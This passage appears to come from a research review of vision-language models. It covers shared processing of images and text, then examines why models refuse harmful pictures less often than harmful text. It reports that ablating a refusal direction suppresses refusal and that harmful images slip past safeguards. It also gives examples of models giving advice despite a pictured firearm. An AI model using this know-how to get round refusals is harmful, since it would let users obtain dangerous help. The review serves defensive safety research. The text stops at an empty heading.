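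The gains were uneven, with Pixtral improving by 17.8 points on sentiment. Without that result, the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Nikankin and colleagues also reported the result from the best combination of layers for each model and task. A 40-layer model has roughly 1,200 combinations under their search rules, so some of the gain probably comes from picking one that scored well by chance. But back-patching also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test of questions about photographs.

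Back-patching could help images because it gives them extra processing, even if resemblance to text doesn't matter. To test this, the researchers back-patched the text tokens in the text tasks. In about 79% of cases, this helped less than back-patching the images. But the models already scored 97% to 99% on the text version of the sentiment task, which left little room for improvement. Back-patching the images repeatedly almost always reduced accuracy, so more processing isn't generally better.

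### Recognising someone too late to recall a fact

Back-patching helped least with factual recall, with gains of 0.3 to 2.4 points. To answer a question about a pictured person, a model has to recognise the person and then retrieve the fact.

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, separated recognizing a subject from recalling facts about it by testing only people, landmarks, paintings and logos that the model could name from a picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of questions correctly when given the subject's name, but 27.6% when given only the picture. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 47.6% and 43.3%. When the question asked for the pictured person's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to name the pictured person.

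To find out when LLaVA passes on a person's identity, Cohen and colleagues swapped in the image tokens of a different entity at a chosen layer. Up to layer 14 of 32, the model always named the new entity. From around layer 20 it usually named the original, because the later tokens had already received the information identifying it. If recognition takes this long, few layers remain for retrieving a fact about the entity.

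In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested 14 multimodal models and found that 11 recalled facts less accurately from images than from text. They also had the models reason in words before answering. The table's text columns give the accuracy of the original language model, where there is one.

| Model | Text | Image | Text, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
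| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Reasoning usually helped more with images than with text. Once a model writes the name of the person in an image, it has text tokens for that person and can use the same route as for a text question.

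Venhoff and colleagues then used gradient-based patching to find which layers mattered for recall. With text, recall depended on early layers at the name's tokens and on middle-to-late layers at the final position. With a picture, three LLaVA-type models used only the later layers, whereas Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups. A linear classifier could identify the pictured object from the question tokens at every layer in Gemma and Qwen, but only at the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models.

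As a causal test, they took the early MLP outputs that the original language model produced for a name and inserted them into the LLaVA models. On questions that only the language model had answered correctly, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy, compared with 16% when they inserted the outputs at random positions and 13% for back-patching. However, they chose the position by estimating where the insertion would push the model most towards the language model's answer, which was always correct in this test. The random positions were chosen without this information, so the 19-point difference overstates how much the early layers explain.

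The explanation also doesn't easily account for the poor result of back-patching. If the only problem were that image tokens represent the person too late, moving their later-layer vectors to an earlier layer should help more than random insertion does. Perhaps the early layers can't use those vectors, or the model completes the recognition at the question tokens, which back-patching doesn't modify.

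In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, Cohen and colleagues froze the image tokens from an early layer up to layer 20 and checked whether the model could still name the entity. The gap between text and image was no smaller for the entities it could still name than for the others. In the version that uses CLIP, the gap was 18.2 points for those entities and 15.4 for the rest. This is another reason to doubt that early recognition is enough by itself to close the gap. But the test froze only the image tokens, so the question tokens could keep processing what they read from them. Some entities that looked recognised early may have needed that later processing.

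### Using a task from text on an image

A model can also transfer an instruction from text to images. When a language model receives examples such as "Greece: Athens" and "Italy: Rome", its activations between a query and its answer form a task vector that represents the task (here, naming a capital city).

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) took task vectors from five text examples and inserted them at the same layer and the corresponding position while the model processed an image. The model received no other indication of the task. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's Latin name. Guessing the most common answer among the examples scored 14%.

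| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Text task vector | Image examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18% | 32% | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% |

The task vector worked better than putting the same examples in the prompt, where the models tended to describe the picture instead. Its advantage was smaller on ordinary questions about photographs, where Idefics2 scored 69% with the task vector and 63% with the examples in the prompt. LLaVA's average includes two tasks, naming baby animals and describing flavours, on which it did no better than guessing.

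Task vectors also transferred from LLaVA's original language model, Vicuna. They gave LLaVA an accuracy of 37%, slightly better than LLaVA's own vectors did. This is good evidence of shared effects in models without any extra alignment training, though the task is shared, not the content of the picture. At a layer where the task vectors grouped by task, the image and text tokens before them still grouped by modality.

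### Tracing features from an image to an answer

Finding important heads and neurons shows which parts of a model matter, but not what each step represents. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, built circuits out of named features in Gemma-3-4B instead. They used transcoders, which have the same form as Top-K SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, here with at most 48 active latents. Because a transcoder can stand in for the MLP, researchers can follow the effect of one latent on another in a later layer. The result is an attribution graph, in which the link from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the strength

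$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is its effect on $t$ per unit of activation. Yang and colleagues fixed the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values for the given input, so that these contributions simply add up. If a latent for planets has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.3 on a latent for Mars, it contributes 1.2. The graph also includes the transcoders' errors.

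For images, the graph starts from 256 image tokens as well as the text tokens. Gemma lets image tokens attend to later image tokens, so the researchers adapted the graph to include those connections. Image tokens are also hard to interpret, so they mapped the regions the image encoder had attended to for each one. People then used these maps and the images that activated each latent most strongly to name the latents and group them into circuits.

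The circuits they describe include:

- **Mars:** Latents for the planet's appearance led to one that responds to both pictures of Mars and the word. Some of the visual latents also activated latents for space shuttles, although the picture contained none.
- **Sea otter:** The picture activated a latent for sea lions, which look similar, and another for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs.
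- **Addition:** A picture of an incomplete sum activated latents for written numerals and groups of three objects in lower layers, and latents for mathematical operations higher up.
- **A hand with six fingers:** The model answered "five". A latent that combined the look of a hand with the number five led directly to the answer, and the researchers found no latent for six.

Yang and colleagues tested the Mars circuit by suppressing its visual latents and activating those they had found for a picture of Earth. Later latents and the model's output then became related to Earth. This confirms that the latents can control the answer in that example, but they judged the effects by inspection and gave no success rate. They also intervened on a version of Gemma whose MLPs had been replaced with transcoders, and this version may behave differently from the original.

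They report that latents combining visual and word meanings emerge only around layer 20 of 34. In earlier layers, the two mostly have separate latents, though the numeral latents may be an exception. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also traced captions back to images and found that nouns and adjectives depended on small sets of image regions. Neither finding measures how much of the circuit the model would use for the same task in text.

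### Shared late processing or a product of the method?

These results may mean that a model processes pictures and words separately at first, then uses shared components to answer the question. Two other studies of where models lose accuracy on images are consistent with this interpretation. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in text questions with pictures and found that most of the loss in accuracy came from recognising natural images, not from receiving input as images. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) compared evidence given as images and as text, and concluded that tasks differ in how well the model can access the visual evidence, not in how it then makes a decision.

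The choice of tasks could also produce this pattern. In Nikankin and colleagues' study, every answer was a single word and the question was the same in both versions, so the model had to do something similar at the end. Some of the overlap at that stage may not be specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found 17 components in Llama-3.2-3B that belonged to the circuits for all six text tasks tested. Comparing the circuit for counting in images with the one for arithmetic in text would show how much of the 38% comes from components that help produce answers whatever the task.

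The measured overlap also depends on the size of the components. Of those 17 shared components, 14 were whole MLP blocks, which count as shared even if each task uses different neurons inside them. Component size may also explain why two studies of Gemma-3-12B seem to disagree. Venhoff and colleagues found that the model recalls facts through the same groups of layers for pictures and names, while Nikankin and colleagues found almost no overlap in the components that process the picture or the name. They can both be right if the model uses different neurons and heads within the same layers.

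Other ways of choosing neurons give much higher overlap. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found a 74.5% overlap between the neurons that reasoning problems activate in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and in a related text-only mathematics model. But it compared two models and counted active neurons whether or not the answer depended on them.

The overlap percentages are therefore weak evidence for either reading. The exchange tests and task vectors are better evidence for common late processing, because they measure whether something from one modality works in the other. Images seem to reach that common stage earlier in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA. All this evidence comes from tasks that are easy to put into words. Nikankin and colleagues left out harder visual problems, such as navigating a visual environment, because current open models did too badly on them for a circuit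 to be informative.

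## Why harmful images are refused less often than harmful text

A multimodal model that refuses a harmful request in text will often answer it when a picture shows the harmful part, even though images and text seem to share much of the model's late processing. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), multimodal models mostly inherit refusal from the language model inside them, because harmful training examples that combine images and text are hard to collect.

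Researchers have proposed two explanations. The shift explanation is that adding an image moves the model's activations into a region that its text-trained refusal mechanism misclassifies as safe. The recognition explanation is that the model either fails to detect the danger in the picture or detects it without triggering a refusal.

### The refusal direction

Both explanations draw on a finding about text-only models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues traced refusal to one direction in a model's activations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes the refusal direction at each layer as the difference between two averages:

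$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}b_j$$

Here $a_1,\dots,a_n$ are the layer's activations on $n$ requests the model refuses, and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ are its activations on $m$ requests the model answers. Each activation comes from a token near the end of the request.

Arditi and colleagues tested the direction on chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing it from the activations at every layer and token made the models answer many more of the requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions. The direction therefore affects whether the models refuse, at least for text.

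However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of unsafe requests and of underspecified ones. Steering with these directions still had similar effects. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

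### How much less often models refuse images

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures of subjects such as guns, alcohol and blood, and generated a caption for each. They told models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. A version of LLaVA avoided a harmful response for 51.9% of the captions about guns but 2.0% of the pictures. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the figures were 86.9% and 5.7%. The language models from which these multimodal models were built avoided harmful responses to captions about as often, so training on images had not removed their ability to refuse harmful text.

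These figures probably overstate the problem, because describing a photograph of a knife or a cigarette is usually harmless. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, used a better test. They combined different questions and images in ten recent models. Their neutral question asked for the steps needed to carry out the activity in the picture. These are the refusal rates, averaged over the ten models:

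| Question | Image | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | none | 92.6% | 79.2–99.6% |
| Harmful | blank | 92.5% | 71.8–98.5% |
| Neutral | written harmful text | 87.5% | 61.7–100% |
| Neutral | harmful picture | 65.3% | 10.4–93.4% |

All ten models refused harmful pictures less often than pictures of harmful text. Refusal therefore seems to depend more on whether the input shows the danger or names it in words than on whether it arrives as pixels or text tokens. Some of the gap may have other causes. Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refuse as text, which raises the refusal rate for text in the comparison, and a picture may convey a harmful purpose less clearly than a sentence.

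They also paired harmful pictures with unrelated, harmless questions, and nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Answering an unrelated harmless question is usually the right response, so these low refusal rates aren't evidence of a safety failure.

### The shift explanation

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested whether even a harmless picture weakens refusal. They used 1,110 harmful text requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model did not need in order to answer. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe responses to 61.5% of the requests with the original pictures, 56.9% with blank ones and 57.2% with pictures covered in noise. The rate was 1.9% with no picture and 5.5% when a caption replaced the picture.

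A blank image had nearly the same effect as a photograph, so the picture's content can't explain most of the failures. Inputs with images also formed a separate cluster in the model's final layer. Liu and colleagues conclude that images move activations away from the region where the language model learned to refuse.

Their repair, CMRM, estimates this shift and reverses it:

$$h^{*}=h_{\text{image}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{text}}-h_{\text{blank}})$$

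Here $h_{\text{image}}$ is the last token's activation for the original input, $h_{\text{text}}$ is its activation for the text alone, and $h_{\text{blank}}$ is its activation for the text with a meaningless image. The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. Another equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would move the activations further from text.

Computing the shift separately for each request cut LLaVA's unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2%. Accuracy on the question-answering test ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 66.1%.

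However, CMRM may not help when the danger is only in the picture. If the original picture is also blank and $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives the text-only activation, which is useful when the text is harmful, as in this experiment. But when the question is harmless and the picture is dangerous, neither $h_{\text{text}}$ nor $h_{\text{blank}}$ contains information about the danger, so the correction cannot add any.

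Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for a shift specifically towards safety. They compared requests that included an image with text-only versions that replaced the image with a caption. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, a linear classifier distinguished safe from unsafe text requests with about 90% accuracy. On requests with images, the same classifier's accuracy fell to about 60%, and it labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

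They then defined a safety direction $s$ as the average activation on safe text minus the average on unsafe text. It points roughly opposite to a refusal direction, although they sorted requests by harmfulness, not by whether the model refused. The shift caused by an image is $m=x_{\text{image}}-x_{\text{caption}}$. The average shift had a cosine above 0.7 with $s$ for unsafe requests that the model answered, but below 0.2 for those it refused. This is only a correlation, and the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

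Their repair, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along the safety direction:

$$\hat{x}=x_{\text{image}}-\frac{m\cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\,s$$

Suppose $s=(2,0)$, the activation with the caption is $(-1,0)$ and the activation with the image is $(0.5,3)$. The shift is $(1.5,3)$, of which $(1.5,0)$ lies along $s$. ShiftDC subtracts that part, which moves the activation with the image to $(-1,3)$. The second coordinate, which may carry visual information, stays the same.

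At the corrected layer, ShiftDC always gives the activation the same position along the safety direction as the captioned version. Its success therefore depends on whether the caption the model writes mentions the danger. When ShiftDC works, it may be because it removes a distortion or because the caption puts the danger into words.

On MM-SafetyBench, a test of prohibited requests, ShiftDC reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful responses from 69.3% to 39.7% when the image contained written text, and from 45.4% to 38.0% when it was a generated picture. Without ShiftDC, the rate for text-only requests was 49.2%, slightly higher than with generated pictures. The same was true of three of the five models tested. Most of the extra failures with images came from written text, but the newer models in Li and colleagues' study refused written text more often than pictures.

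Xu and colleagues tried to find where refusal starts. They used the logit lens, which applies the language model's output matrix at each layer, to find the layers where words such as "sorry" gained the most probability. Blocking attention to harmful words at these layers weakened refusal more than blocking it at other layers. At the same layers, the average activations of matching images and captions had low cosine similarity.

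Adding a caption's average activation to the image tokens made models refuse harmful images more often, especially at the layers where refusal starts. This fits the shift explanation, but the caption also describes the danger, which could itself lead to more refusals. A model trained to align image activations with caption activations at every layer avoided harmful responses to 30.8% of gun pictures, compared with 1.2% for LLaVA-1.5, though it also received related text that a search system retrieved for each image.

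### The recognition explanation

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studied requests whose text seems harmless without the picture. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text stated the harm, but only 53.3% when the picture revealed it.

The 53.3% matches Qwen3-VL-8B's result on the SIUO benchmark, where the text and picture are harmful only together. In one example, someone asks for a slogan for an eating challenge, and the picture shows a dangerous amount of food. If the figure comes from SIUO, the two percentages were probably measured on different requests, not on the same requests presented as text and as images.

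The study also used the HoliSafe benchmark, which allows harmful text and harmful pictures to be compared under the same scoring. Qwen3-VL-8B failed to refuse 33% of harmful texts with harmless pictures and 92% of harmless texts with harmful pictures. The scoring checks for refusal phrases, so a response that only warns the user counts as a failure. VLSBench, also in the study, is more lenient and counts an appropriate warning as safe, according to the rules reproduced in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026).

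Xiao and colleagues then inspected 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures, 100 from VLSBench and 100 from SIUO. In 37%, the response showed no sign that the model had noticed the danger. For example, a user sent a picture of a woman pointing a gun at a man and asked how to communicate clearly in a high-pressure situation, and the model gave ordinary communication advice. In the other 63%, the model responded to the dangerous content but did not treat it as a safety matter. When a user asked about changing parts of a "mechanical item", the model identified the item as a firearm and still gave general advice.

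The researchers judged this from the responses alone. A model could represent the gun internally without mentioning it, so the 37% may include cases where it detected the danger. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) offers similar evidence from requests with several images, describing responses that include safety considerations but still provide the harmful procedure.

#### Wording and attention

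To find out what triggers refusal, Xiao and colleagues took 300 pictures from MM-SafetyBench and paired each with two questions that had the same purpose, one that named the harm and one that used harmless wording. In middle layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the activations for the two versions were similar along an axis for general meaning but clearly separated along a refusal axis. Both versions included the same picture, so the activation shift caused by adding an image can't explain the difference.

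They next measured attention in the layers where adding a refusal direction had the largest effect on harmless requests (layers 19–30 in Qwen and 20–48 in Gemma). They identified harmful words with a word list and harmful image tokens with LatentLens. When the models refused harmful text, the harmful words received 16.23% of the attention paid to text tokens. When the models failed to refuse a request with a harmful picture, the harmful image tokens received 2.98% of the attention paid to image tokens.

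These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that the harmful image tokens received less attention than the harmful words. Suppose the text receives 10% of all attention in one request and the image receives 90% in the other. The harmful words then receive 1.6% of all attention, and the harmful image tokens receive 2.7%. The percentages also don't account for how many tokens are harmful. If 1% of the image tokens are harmful, 2.98% is about three times the share they would get if attention were spread evenly, but if 10% are harmful, it is less than a third.

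LatentLens may also miss harmful image tokens, which would make their share look too small. And because the study compares requests the model refused with requests it failed to refuse, it can't separate the effect of using a picture from other causes of failure. Comparing refused and answered requests that all contain harmful pictures would address this problem.

#### Transferring a signal from harmful text

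Xiao and colleagues also tested whether activations from harmful text could make a model refuse harmful requests with pictures. At each layer, they computed

$$v=\mu_{\text{harmful text}}-\mu_{\text{failed image}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average activation, over harmful text that the model refused or over risky requests with images that it did not refuse. They added $v$ to the model's activations and measured the change in the refusal score

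$$R=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the response starts with a refusal word. Raising $p$ from 1% to 50% increases $R$ by 4.6.

At many layers, adding $v$ raised the score for both risky and harmless requests with images. At layer 16 of Qwen and layer 15 of Gemma, it raised the score much more for risky requests than for harmless ones. Both layers come just before those most directly involved in refusal. Xiao and colleagues conclude that adding $v$ at these layers makes the model more sensitive to risk, not simply more likely to refuse.

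The way $v$ was constructed limits the evidence for this. At the layer and token position where $v$ was measured, adding it moves the average representation of failed requests exactly to that of the harmful text the model refuses, so more refusal is unsurprising. Harmless requests start elsewhere and need not end up near that average, which could also explain why the effect is selective.

Their repair, SRT (safety-awareness representation transfer), starts from the most selective direction and adjusts it through training. The training loss preserves the direction's effects on risky requests, while reducing its effects on harmless ones in later layers and in the output. The model itself stays frozen. They used 300 examples from VLSBench and 217 harmless ones from MM-Vet, a test of general ability. These are the percentages of responses that each benchmark counted as failures:

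| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B | With ShiftDC | With SRT | Gemma-3-12B | With ShiftDC | With SRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIUO | 46.7 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 68.9 | 57.5 | 23.4 |
| VLSBench | 34.1 | 35.1 | 1.5 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 3.0 |
| HoliSafe, harmful picture only | 92.5 | 80.6 | 64.5 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 64.6 |
| HoliSafe, harmful text only | 33.3 | 42.2 | 8.0 | 52.2 | 55.3 | 16.5 |

SRT did much better than ShiftDC, although both models still failed on about 64% of HoliSafe's harmful pictures. SRT doesn't need training examples from the benchmark it is tested on. Its examples came from VLSBench, which may have improved its result there, but training on SIUO instead gave Qwen a similar VLSBench failure rate of 3.2%. Most of Qwen's improvement was present before training, when the unadjusted direction cut failures to 25.1% on SIUO and 3.9% on VLSBench.

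On SIUO, the share of Qwen's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the improvement didn't come only from refusing more. Qwen's score on MM-Vet also rose slightly, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities, because the researchers used all of MM-Vet in training. Its score on MME, which they did not use in training, barely changed.

### Which observations would separate the explanations

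The recognition explanation covers two problems. A model that doesn't recognize a gun needs better perception, whereas one that recognizes it but doesn't refuse needs a stronger connection between the gun and refusal. The table compares the predictions for each problem, assuming that it occurs alone and that the shift is the same for every request.

| | Activations shift | Danger unnoticed | Danger noticed but not connected to refusal |
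|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a blank image | refused less often | refused as usual | refused as usual |
| Can the model name the danger if asked? | yes | no | yes |
| Can a classifier trained on image inputs detect danger? | as well as in text | poorly | yes |
| Repair that should work | subtract the shift | improve perception or add an accurate caption | strengthen the connection through training or steering |

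The blank-image test supports the shift explanation for LLaVA-1.5, but much less for newer models. In Li and colleagues' study, a blank image lowered refusal by more than two percentage points in only two of the ten models, and raised it by ten points in Qwen3-VL-2B. ShiftDC also had only a small effect on most of Xiao and colleagues' tests, which suggests that a shift isn't the main problem in Qwen3-VL-8B or Gemma-3-12B.

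Zou and colleagues' classifiers are evidence against a constant shift even in LLaVA-1.5. Moving every activation by the same amount would leave safe and unsafe requests just as easy to separate, so a classifier trained on image inputs should match the 90% accuracy achieved on text. It reached only about 65%. Either the last token contained less information about whether the request was unsafe, or the shift varied from one request to another.

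Li and colleagues' results suggest that the problem often arises before refusal. They found between 48 and 130 neurons in each model that contribute to refusing harmful text. Setting these neurons to their average values on safe requests lowered refusal of harmful pictures with a neutral question by 20 points on average. So when a model refuses a picture, it partly uses the same neurons as for text. When a model fails to refuse a picture, the information about danger may not reach those neurons in a usable form.

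Researchers could separate the explanations more clearly by keeping the harmful picture in the request and adding a caption that names the danger. If the model then refused, recognition was probably the problem, because the picture could still cause a shift. If it refused only after they removed the picture, the shift explanation would be more likely. For failures that the caption fixes, they could measure the separate harmfulness and refusal directions without the caption. A strong harmfulness signal with a weak refusal signal would mean that the model had detected the danger but not connected it to refusal.

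Steering with a refusal direction from text is less informative about the cause, even after centring corrects for the average difference between images and text. A strong enough push towards refusal could make the model refuse harmful images regardless of why it had failed to refuse them before.

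## Whether safety directions and features found in text work on images

Models refuse harmful pictures less often than harmful text. Whatever the cause, a safety direction found in text might still work on pictures. If it does, researchers could strengthen refusal without collecting harmful images, and the result would be evidence that the model represents danger similarly in text and pictures. Most research so far is on refusal, with much less on features for other concerns such as deception or bias.

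### Steering with a refusal direction from text

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini computed refusal directions from text alone in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*. For each model, they started with 100 harmful requests from the MaliciousInstruct dataset and 100 harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset, and kept only the harmful requests that the model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. At every layer, they took the usual difference between the two groups' average activations and scaled it to length 1.

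Next, they asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe pictures from a dataset called ViSU. While the model processed a picture, they changed the activation $h$ at one layer to

$$h+\alpha\,(h\cdot d)\,d$$

Here $d$ is the refusal direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The dot product $h\cdot d$, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends along the refusal direction. The method amplifies whichever tendency the activation already has, pushing it towards refusal if the projection is positive and away from refusal if it is negative.

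With $\alpha = 1$, all three models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones at most layers. The direction came from text, so it must carry some information that also distinguishes safe pictures from unsafe ones. But the steered models refused many safe pictures too. Gemma refused 96.4% of them when steered at layer 10. Changing the strength didn't solve this. Stronger steering made Qwen3-VL and InternVL refuse more of both safe and unsafe pictures, and Gemma became less safe once $\alpha$ reached 2.

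### Why the models refused safe pictures

D'Incà and colleagues traced the problem to how images project onto the refusal direction. In Gemma, both safe and unsafe images had large positive projections. The direction also separated safe from unsafe images poorly in Qwen3-VL and InternVL. They attribute this to a component that all images share, which points partly along the refusal direction.

Suppose safe pictures have an average projection of 2.6 and unsafe ones 3.4. Both are positive, so the formula pushes both groups towards refusal, the safe pictures almost as strongly as the unsafe ones.

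To correct this, the researchers estimated the shared component from randomly coloured images, which depict nothing, though the model processes them like any other picture. They averaged the activations for 128 of these images and subtracted the average from each picture's activation, a step called centring. If the coloured images have an average projection of 3.0, centring moves the safe pictures to −0.4 and the unsafe ones to +0.4, so only the unsafe ones get a push towards refusal.

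Centring moves the zero point but leaves the difference between the two groups at 0.8, so the information that separates them was already there. D'Incà and colleagues report that centring improves separation, but they measure this with cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the activation vector. If the vectors in the example have a length of 20 before centring and 4 after, the cosines change from 0.13 and 0.17 to −0.1 and 0.1. The gap between the cosines grows from 0.04 to 0.2, although the projections are no further apart. The drop in refusals of safe pictures is better evidence that centring helps.

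The large projections can be consistent with Zou and colleagues' finding that adding an image moves a model's activations towards those of safe text, because the two studies use different reference points. For example, if text requests have an average projection of 4 when the model answers them and 8 when it refuses, a picture with a projection of 3 is closer to the answered requests, even though its projection is positive.

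### How MARS decides what to steer

The full method, called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), adds rules for which pictures to steer, how strongly and at which layer. It starts with the centred projection

$$p=(h-\mu)\cdot d$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the coloured images. If $p$ is zero or negative, MARS leaves the activation alone. If $p$ is positive, the new activation is

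$$h+r\,d$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages from text, one for refused requests and one for answered ones. D'Incà and colleagues write the push as a multiple of the projection, but they also divide by the size of the projection, so it cancels out except for a tiny constant. A picture with a projection of 0.01 therefore gets the same push as one with a projection of 4, provided that both are equally far from the nearer text average.

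MARS uses the refusal direction first to flag any picture that projects further towards refusal than the coloured images do on average, and then to push the flagged pictures towards refusal. The push alone can cause refusals, as it did with Gemma's safe pictures at layer 10, so the main evidence that the direction transfers to images is how well it flags unsafe pictures without flagging safe ones.

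Choosing the layer requires no harmful pictures either. The researchers recomputed the refusal direction from 100 new harmful requests and 100 new harmless ones. They favoured layers where the old and new directions agreed, where the text averages classified the new requests correctly, and where harmless requests lay clearly on the safe side. In the five models they tested, they chose layers between 22 and 26.

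### Gains and costs

The table shows the percentage of ViSU pictures each model refused to caption and its accuracy on MMMU, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects.

| Model | Unsafe | Unsafe, MARS | Safe | Safe, MARS | MMMU | MMMU, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 50.1 | 50.1 |
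| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 50.8 | 38.2 |

MARS made every model refuse many more unsafe pictures. Gemma and the two Qwen models refused few additional safe pictures, but InternVL refused about one in ten. This may be because ordinary photographs share features that coloured images lack, such as objects and people, so subtracting the average for coloured images removes only part of what safe photographs have in common.

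D'Incà and colleagues conclude that MARS generally preserves performance on ordinary tasks. It did in four models, but Qwen3.5 lost 12.6 points on MMMU and 11.1 on MMMU-Pro, a harder version. The captioning test had shown no sign of this problem, since Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of the safe pictures. Perhaps many exam questions have positive projections, or the push changes Qwen3.5's answers without making it refuse.

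The HADES benchmark is a more relevant test of safety than captioning unsafe pictures, which is often harmless. In the version the researchers used, each harmful picture comes with a neutrally worded request for instructions on how to carry out the activity it shows. MARS raised the refusal rate from 17.9% to 59.2% in Gemma and from 16.7% to 88.3% in InternVL. When the harm was named in the text, the unmodified Gemma refused 85.7% of the time and the unmodified InternVL 76.6%, so MARS brought only InternVL above its usual refusal rate for harmful wording.

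HADES has two weaknesses as evidence of transfer. Its pictures contain written cues, so a model may refuse because of the text. The benchmark also has no safe pictures, so a method can do well by refusing everything. SASA, a rival method trained on multimodal data, made Gemma refuse 100% of the HADES requests, but also 71.1% of the safe pictures in ViSU.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". They also ran the HADES responses through Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL's responses contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 79.8% of the responses as safe. So at least 8.5% of the responses contained a refusal phrase but were classified as unsafe. Some of these classifications may be wrong, because Llama Guard doesn't receive the pictures.

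The direction also increased refusals for videos paired with harmless-sounding requests, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. A weak refusal direction can still help with images. LLaVA-1.5 13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful text requests, yet the direction computed from them raised its refusal rate for unsafe ViSU pictures by 28.1 points.

### Which controls the researchers ran

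D'Incà and colleagues removed parts of MARS one at a time. Without centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe pictures and InternVL refused 63.9%, which confirms that the shared image component causes most of the false alarms in these two models. When they steered every layer instead of one, Gemma and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of unsafe pictures. Using 8 coloured images worked nearly as well as using 128.

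They also compared MARS with SASA and two methods that need no multimodal training data. None of these comparisons replaces the refusal direction with a random one of the same length, so they don't show how much of the result depends on the direction itself.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes this control for a different direction, which contrasts requests with an image and requests without one. This direction raised refusal more than a random direction of equal size did in 13 of 15 settings, or 11 after correcting for the 15 comparisons. The random directions had almost no effect on average, as judged by a language model.

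This makes it less likely that MARS works just because any large push causes refusal. But the direction in the audit came from comparing inputs with and without an image, not harmful and safe requests. A direction can therefore produce more refusals than random ones without representing danger.

*Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?* (Han, Choi and Takahashi, 2026) found that intervening on rank-1 difference-in-means (DiM) refusal directions worked in the language model's layers but not in image encoders or projectors.

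### Claude's security features on images

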